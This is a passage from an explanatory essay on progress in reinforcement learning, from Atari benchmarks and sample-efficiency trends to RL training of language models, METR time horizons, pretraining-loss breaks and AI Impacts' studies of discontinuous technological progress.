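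Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion, about 41 years of continuous play, to pass it in Skiing, the last game. The human tester's Skiing score was hard to beat, at about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score.

Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games through incremental improvements. R2D2 was already above the baseline in 52, and a version of R2D2 that could also switch between discount rates reached 54. Each of Agent57's changes improved its results on a set of ten especially hard games, and it needed all the changes to beat the baseline in all ten.

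### SimPLe and the retuned baselines

Other researchers tried to train programs to play the games with much less experience. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, gave their program, SimPLe, only 100,000 interactions, or about two hours of play, with each of 26 games. SimPLe trains a network to predict the next image and reward, then practises inside this simulation for a total of 15.2 million steps per game.

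"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" reported that SimPLe was much more sample-efficient than Rainbow in almost every game. Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe in more than half of the games, and more than ten times as much in Freeway. This seemed to show that learning a model of the game was a major advance.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted that the simulation was the reason. A memory of past steps records exactly what happened in the situations it contains. They argued that a program that uses an imperfect simulator only to generate more steps from those situations should probably not learn more than it could by replaying the real ones.

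They tested this by changing three of Rainbow's settings. It now updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and added up 20 rewards in its multi-step targets instead of three. Rainbow then matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. It beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, although it trained on only 3.2 million replayed steps.

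Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached a similar conclusion with a version of Rainbow that made eight updates after every step, 32 times the usual number. It beat SimPLe in 13 games and lost to it in 13. In Freeway, where SimPLe's advantage had been greatest, it scored 25 to SimPLe's 16.7. Training took less than a day on an eight-core processor, compared with more than three weeks for SimPLe.

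Kaiser and colleagues had also tuned their Rainbow baseline, but for a budget of a million steps, ten times what the programs had in the test. In a later version of their paper, they accepted that a retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe. They also pointed out that van Hasselt and colleagues had used SimPLe's scores from the paper's first draft, which had since improved. Against the improved scores, van Hasselt's version of Rainbow also won 13 games and lost 13.

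So most of the apparent leap of March 2019 came from comparing SimPLe with Rainbow on Rainbow's standard settings, which suited training runs 500 times as long. Rainbow had been public since October 2017. SimPLe still learned faster in half of the games, and in Pong it scored 12.8, compared with 1.3 for Kielak's version of Rainbow. SimPLe also gave other researchers a reason to test what Rainbow could do with two hours of play, much as DQN had prompted Liang and colleagues to test linear learners.

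### How many runs lie behind a gain

The 100,000-interaction test became a benchmark known as Atari 100k, and papers soon reported higher median scores on it for new programs. Most papers based their scores on three or five training runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) asked how many of the reported gains would appear again if the experiments were repeated. They trained five published programs 100 times on each of the 26 games, then drew small samples from the results to see how much the median varied.

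Scores varied a great deal from run to run. Researchers commonly assumed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but a reliable median score took 50 to 100. Few groups have the computing power for that many, since even five runs on the full set of Atari games, at 200 million frames per game, take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

Small samples also bias the median, by different amounts for different programs. On a scale where 1 is human level, the expected median for a program called SPR was about 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100. That bias is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 improvement over an earlier program, DrQ.

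Some gains came from a change in how programs were scored. Researchers usually tested a program at the end of training, but the team behind the program CURL reported the highest score it reached during training. CURL's published results were better than those of van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow. When Agarwal and colleagues tested both programs the same way, the retuned Rainbow was clearly better.

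"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommended giving a range of plausible values for each result and replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. The interquartile mean varies less than the median with the same number of runs. It also uses more of the data, since a program can score zero in nearly half the games without lowering its median.

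These problems cast more doubt on small gains than on large ones. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the difference between DQN's median of 79% and Rainbow's 223%, but it could easily change the order of programs whose medians are a few points apart. A series of small gains can look like steady progress even if several would disappear if the experiments were repeated.

### Dorner's trend in sample efficiency

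To separate better learning from more data, Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared how many frames each program needed to reach a given median score on the 57 games, using training curves from published papers. A program that needs half as many frames as another is twice as sample-efficient.

The best sample efficiency, measured by the frames needed to match DQN's score, doubled about every 11 months. Measured against the scores of later agents, it doubled every 10 months for double DQN, 15 for dueling DQN and 18 for distributional DQN. All four rates are faster than Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

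The amount of experience grew even faster. The projects that used the most went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, doubling about every seven months. The best median score doubled every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, but only every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame.

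At a fixed number of training frames, scores improved quickly in 2015, hardly at all in 2016, and quickly again in 2017, once distributional learning had appeared. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements and needed a new idea to find more. An exponential curve fitted to the whole period hides this pause. A forecast based only on 2016 would have underestimated the progress made in 2017.

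The estimates are rough. Dorner had no training curve for MuZero, which could have changed the trend. He also found no improvement in sample efficiency on the full set of games after 2018, partly because researchers had turned to the hardest games or to very short training runs. Two of the most striking short-run results of 2019 came from retuned versions of Rainbow. He sees these results as a sign more of new attention to the problem than of new ideas.

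*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, a program based on Agent57 that beat the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with Agent57's 78 billion. This 200-fold gain in two and a half years means efficiency doubled about every four months, much faster than Dorner's trend. However, the figure depends on the slowest game for each program. The median gain across games was 35-fold, while Skiing improved 721-fold. Agent57's designers had also aimed for human level in every game, not for efficiency, so there was probably a lot of room to improve efficiency.

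### The EfficientZero exchange

In November 2021, two months after their conversation about AlphaGo, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a new result on Atari 100k. EfficientZero, a program derived from MuZero, had just achieved mean and median scores 2.7 and 2.8 times as high as the previous bests.

MuZero learns a model of the game by predicting rewards, values and its own moves, which gives it only a few numbers to learn from at each step. EfficientZero's model also predicts the network's internal description of the next screen, which is at least a few hundred numbers, so it can learn much more from the same two hours of play. Beth Barnes, another participant, called this a "super obvious" idea that people had been discussing since about 2018, and wondered why DeepMind had not tried it.

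Because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view that progress is mostly continuous in crowded fields. He also said that a ratio of scores meant little. He and Christiano agreed that the important measure was how many frames the previous best program would need to catch up. Nobody in the conversation had measured that, but the writer Gwern guessed that the more data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

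Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but replied that even a fourfold gain would be in line with recent years. He guessed that the best program had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next. If we assume that EfficientZero came a year after the previous best program, we can convert his guesses and Dorner's doubling times into a lead over the trend. The tenfold row is for comparison, since Yudkowsky had mentioned that figure as a possibility.

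| Gain in sample efficiency | Lead if efficiency doubles every 8 months (Christiano's guesses) | Every 10 months (Dorner's fastest) | Every 18 months (Dorner's slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 21 months | 48 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a tenfold gain equals about four years of progress, far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The comparison is loose because Dorner measured longer training runs on more games. But EfficientZero would have needed a gain of more than a hundredfold to be ten years ahead at any of these rates.

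Christiano also argued that few people had been trying. The previous record belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group, and MuZero had not held the record when it came out. SPR had a good method for predicting the game but no tree search. MuZero used tree search with a cruder prediction method. Combining SPR's prediction method with tree search was an obvious step for anyone willing to do the difficult programming. If DeepMind had already made a serious attempt and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of such a big improvement.

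Richard Ngo, who also took part, anticipated an objection. DeepMind considered learning from little data important for building general AI, and it had used Atari as a test for years. If it had still neglected this benchmark, perhaps companies do not work as hard on the path to general AI as Christiano's argument requires. Yudkowsky similarly argued that the final step to powerful AI might also come from a line of work that had received little attention for two years, and that it could then be as abrupt as EfficientZero.

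Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. He expected any work close to transformative AI to attract at least a thousand times as much effort as sample-efficient Atari, because so much money would be at stake. He said he would have been surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial to robotics, where large, well-funded teams were already competing.

EfficientZero's lead over the trend was probably between a few months and a few years, which is too small to falsify the continuous view. It does not support that view much either, because Christiano's prediction is about crowded fields, and he argued that EfficientZero's field was not crowded. The best evidence from Atari is the record on the main set of games, where several groups competed for years. Exponential curves fit that record fairly well, but it includes a year of stagnation and a fourfold rise in six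 months.

### Doing without replay and the target network

Most of DQN's successors kept both experience replay and the target network, a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed periodically. The target network delays learning because a newly discovered reward cannot affect the estimates for earlier states until the copy is next refreshed. Kapturowski and colleagues therefore had MEME compute its targets from the current network and kept the frozen copy only as a safeguard. MEME skips an update if its estimate is already far from the frozen copy's and the update would push it further away.

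In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues removed both techniques in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their program plays many copies of a game at once, so its latest experience is varied enough to train on without a memory of old steps. It also uses layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside the network, to keep its estimates from growing without limit. They proved that temporal-difference learning can converge with this kind of network, a kind of guarantee researchers lacked when they turned away from neural networks in the 1990s. The program was competitive with Rainbow on Atari.

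Replay made a large difference in DQN's ablations, but those tested only a program that played one copy of the game and had no layer normalisation. DQN needed varied experience and stable estimates, and replay and the target network were only one way to get them. Gallici and colleagues still used Q-learning.

In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind described how they had a computer discover a learning rule. They trained many agents on a large number of games and gradually adjusted the rule so that agents using it learned to score more. The resulting rule beat every existing human-designed one on Atari, though a high score was to be expected there because those games had been used to develop the rule. It also outperformed several leading methods on tests that had not been used to develop it, which is better evidence that it is useful more generally.

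## Reinforcement learning on language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. This first stage is *pretraining*. From 2022, AI companies made reinforcement learning a standard second stage, and in 2024 it produced "reasoning models" that were far better at mathematics and programming. The argument about DQN then started again. Some people thought reinforcement learning had given the models a new ability, while others thought an old training method had brought out abilities the models already had from pretraining.

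The terms of reinforcement learning carry over directly to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. DQN chose among at most 18 actions, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Pretraining makes this manageable by giving nearly all of those tokens a negligible probability at each step.

### From REINFORCE to groups of answers

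With REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 method, one lucky episode can change the policy too much. The program also needs new episodes after each update, because the old ones came from the previous policy.

Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI reduced both problems in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Their method, PPO, estimates an action's *advantage* $A$, which is how much better it turned out than a second network, the critic, had expected. It then maximises

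$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Once training has raised the probability to 12%, the ratio is 1.2 and the program gains nothing by raising it further. This limit lets PPO train several times on the same batch of experience before collecting more.

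PPO was not a leap on Atari. It had the best average score over all of training in 30 of the 49 games tested, but an existing method, ACER, did better in most games by the end of training. PPO became popular largely because it was simple and worked on many problems without much tuning.

Language models posed another difficulty, since nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on a solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

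The reward network gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer one option to the other, as in Elo ratings. If one option scores a point higher, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 73%.

OpenAI applied this to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). The team first trained the model on human-written example answers, then used PPO with a reward network trained on human rankings. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because otherwise a model can produce odd answers that the reward network overrates. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the PPO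 stage used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

PPO's critic is usually about as large as the language model itself, which makes training expensive. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model answer the same question many times and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

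$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a maths question, and each earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and PPO's clipping limits the update.

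| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. DQN had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

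DeepSeek's first gains were modest. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, so that it could identify mistakes and try another approach. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o.

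OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used for reinforcement learning, and also with the computation used for each answer. But the company didn't publish how much computation it used. GPT-4o is also only an approximate baseline, because OpenAI gave no score for o1's own base model.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, provided a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. Simple rules set the reward according to whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct, whether a program passed its tests, and whether the reasoning and answer were in the requested format.

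| AIME 2024 | Before | After | After, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 12% | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero | 15.6% | 77.9% | 86.7% |

The R1-Zero scores come from the version of DeepSeek's paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The January version gave 71.0% for a single answer. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to go back and check its work. Its answers were also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added supervised training to make R1, the model it released to the public.

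DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. This took 512 graphics processors a little over eight days, which DeepSeek valued at \$202,000. DeepSeek's figures for V3, the base model, imply that the reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much processor time as building V3. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a large gain in measured performance with few additional resources, but it relied on a model that had already been pretrained.

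Companies soon used more computation for reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training computation for o3 as for its predecessor, o1, and in July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A company that starts with reinforcement learning at 4% of pretraining computation can increase it 25-fold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total training computation, unless pretraining shrinks.

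The ideas had been accumulating for some time. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own chains of reasoning when they lead to right answers. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a reasoning model with scores similar to R1's in the same week R1 came out. Two groups had also arrived at expert iteration at almost the same time. Once pretrained models could solve some hard problems, several teams could get large gains from methods like these.

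### A new ability or a more reliable one

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of the sceptical reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let each model try a problem $k$ times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called *pass@k*.

With one attempt, the trained models did much better than their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

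A base model might solve each of ten problems 2% of the time, while the trained model solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 72%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.4% on average and the trained model 80%. In this example, training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

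Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were mostly ones their base models were already fairly likely to produce. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did widen a model's range. DeepSeek's 2024 paper had reported a similar limit on reinforcement learning, which improved the answer its model gave most often but not the chance that at least one of many answers was right.

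*Spurious Rewards* (2025), a paper by Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere, supports this too. They trained a maths model from Qwen, a Chinese model family, with random rewards, and its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Random rewards did not work on other model families, so results from Qwen models are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

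Other researchers replied that pass@k overstates the ability of base models. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hardest problems they examined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) used another model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. When an attempt counted only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts.

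Longer and more varied training may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak.

Yuan and colleagues had more control over what their model knew beforehand. For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), they invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. This taught the model a new way to use functions it already knew, and it also became better at longer combinations that it had never practised. Supervised training on the same problems produced little improvement on the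 longer combinations.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so training has to start with problems the pretrained model can sometimes solve. But training on easier problems can raise the model's success rate on a harder one above zero, and it can then learn from that problem too. Yue and colleagues mostly studied short training runs on familiar contest problems, which leave little room for this process.

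The distinction between ability and reliability also stops being useful on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The first model could do the task in principle, but nobody could run or check that many attempts. More reliable use of old skills can therefore produce an ability that is new in practice.

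### Whether the trends bent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated how long the best models' time horizon took to double (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks |
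|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress on both sets of tasks has been faster in recent years. The latest rate gives 8.2 doublings in two years. These would have taken 4.4 years at the long-run rate, so models ended up about 2.4 years ahead of the trend.

The size of the acceleration depends partly on the choice of tasks. The update lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 take.

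In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans to the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. For that reason, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, doubted that anyone could tell whether the latest acceleration was real.

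In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

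*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested for a break more formally. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures of AI capability and checked how well the curves predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and Epoch AI's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best. It started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the date and sharpness of the break are less certain than the acceleration.

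The one-off jump was small by AI Impacts' standard. According to Epoch AI, the record index score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. If earlier models improved at a third to a half of that rate, they gained 5 to 7.5 points a year. On Anthropic's version of the index, which has a similar scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and o1 scored 142.5 that December. This 12.5-point gain in half a year would have taken 1.7 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate, so o1 was one or two years ahead of trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of at least 50 points.

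### How much reinforcement learning explains

The best evidence that the second stage deserves credit comes from models with nearly identical pretraining. A base model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared this loss with the capability index in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. The comparison includes these OpenAI models, with their losses as given in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家).

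| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4o mainly through more pretraining, and it gained 10 points. The reasoning models gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

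In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concluded from OpenAI's data that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training (everything done after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models.

Still, post-training involves more than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that at about the same time, companies also began to use more computation on each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning. These changes are hard to separate, but extra computation alone did little for the older GPT-4o, which scored only 13% on the AIME when OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 of its answers. Much of o1's gain therefore seems to come from learning to use the extra computation well.

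The pattern across tasks also fits a role for reinforcement learning. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and supply a reward. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure, and companies had also worked hardest on programming and mathematics in ways other than reinforcement learning.

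Anthropic's record is harder to explain. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nostalgebraist suggested that both speedups might be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. The Claude scores fit this only partly, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same loss and came out in February 2025, well before Anthropic's speedup.

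METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and gave a different explanation. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

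METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, according to passages that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could still be right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

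### A break in pretraining itself

The sharpest measured break in trend in 2026 was in pretraining. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

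A year of progress at the new rate equals about seven years at the old one, so the lead over the earlier trend grows by about six years annually. The lead had not reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold by November 2026, but it would pass it in the autumn of 2027 if the new rate lasted that long.

Reinforcement learning cannot be the direct cause of the acceleration, since the loss is measured on the base model, before that stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

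In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gave the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. The published losses are consistent with that. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. A straight line between them falls by roughly 0.043 a year, twice the rate that Cotra and Denain use as the old trend. Some of the break is therefore the end of a stall, as it was with AlphaGo. But since February the loss has fallen more than three times as fast as even that line.

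The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI had little held-out data and that the models after GPT-4 split text into tokens differently, which can change the loss.

OpenAI also links the new mathematical proofs of 2026 to pretraining. Its researchers had been testing their models on open problems for more than a year, and the "groundbreaking results" began once they upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has created, a view close to that of Yue and colleagues.

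However, he acknowledges that written-out reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. thezvi objected that even if loss fell as mathematics improved, this does not show that one caused the other, because so much else was improving at the same time. A test equivalent to DQN's ablations would apply the newest reinforcement learning to an older base model and give it the same open problems.

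## What forecasters learned from headline results, 2015 to 2026

The break in OpenAI's pretraining losses should surprise a forecaster more if sharp breaks are rare. To estimate how rare they are across technology, AI Impacts assembled 21 case studies covering 38 trends and compared each new data point with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of the extrapolation.

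| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
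| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

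Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or less clear. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. Such jumps made up 14% of progress in the average trend.

Big jumps are probably rarer in technology generally than in the trends studied, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. They offer their figures only as a loose upper bound and warn that many of their sources are unreliable.

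The figures are also hard to apply to AI. The average trend had 0.001 clear century-sized jumps a year, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a benchmark that gets ten new records in a year, the yearly rate gives a 0.1% chance of such a jump, while the rate per data point gives about 13%. The trends often went decades between records, so they can't show which rate applies to a field where new records come every few weeks.

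### Where the jumps happened

Jumps were much more common in the study's "product features", such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, than in measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more each. The six measures closer to a product's purpose averaged 0.3, and none of their jumps reached 100 years.

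A record is easier to break if nobody minds what gets worse. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could hit a city from 75 miles away, but not a particular target in it. The first Atlantic cable was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, a laboratory can often raise a benchmark score by using more computing power, as DeepMind did with Ape-X.

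The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cause a jump in a record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then improved faster than ships, but they could not set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. By then it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump. Similarly, the Go networks of 2014 were improving quickly but were still weaker than the best tree-search programs.

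Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The researchers describe this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

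### What the history implies for AI

Image recognition and chess were the only AI trends in the study, and neither jumped ten years ahead of trend. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 were at most a little over five years ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are rare in technology and that the researchers have seen no convincing argument for expecting one in AI, though they consider the question open.

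One of those arguments involves AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess and shogi as well as Go. The researchers had not checked whether it was a jump, or whether anyone had already tried hard to build one program for several games. They said they would think further jumps more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had been working to improve. AlphaGo Zero arguably qualifies, because Christiano's best guess was that it came about ten years ahead of trend, and programmers had worked on Go for decades, though in small teams.

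Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast or far enough to dominate. That reply looks weaker now that METR has attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's models, as of October 2026, to the company's use of AI in its own research. The historical trends cannot show whether the loop will keep getting faster.

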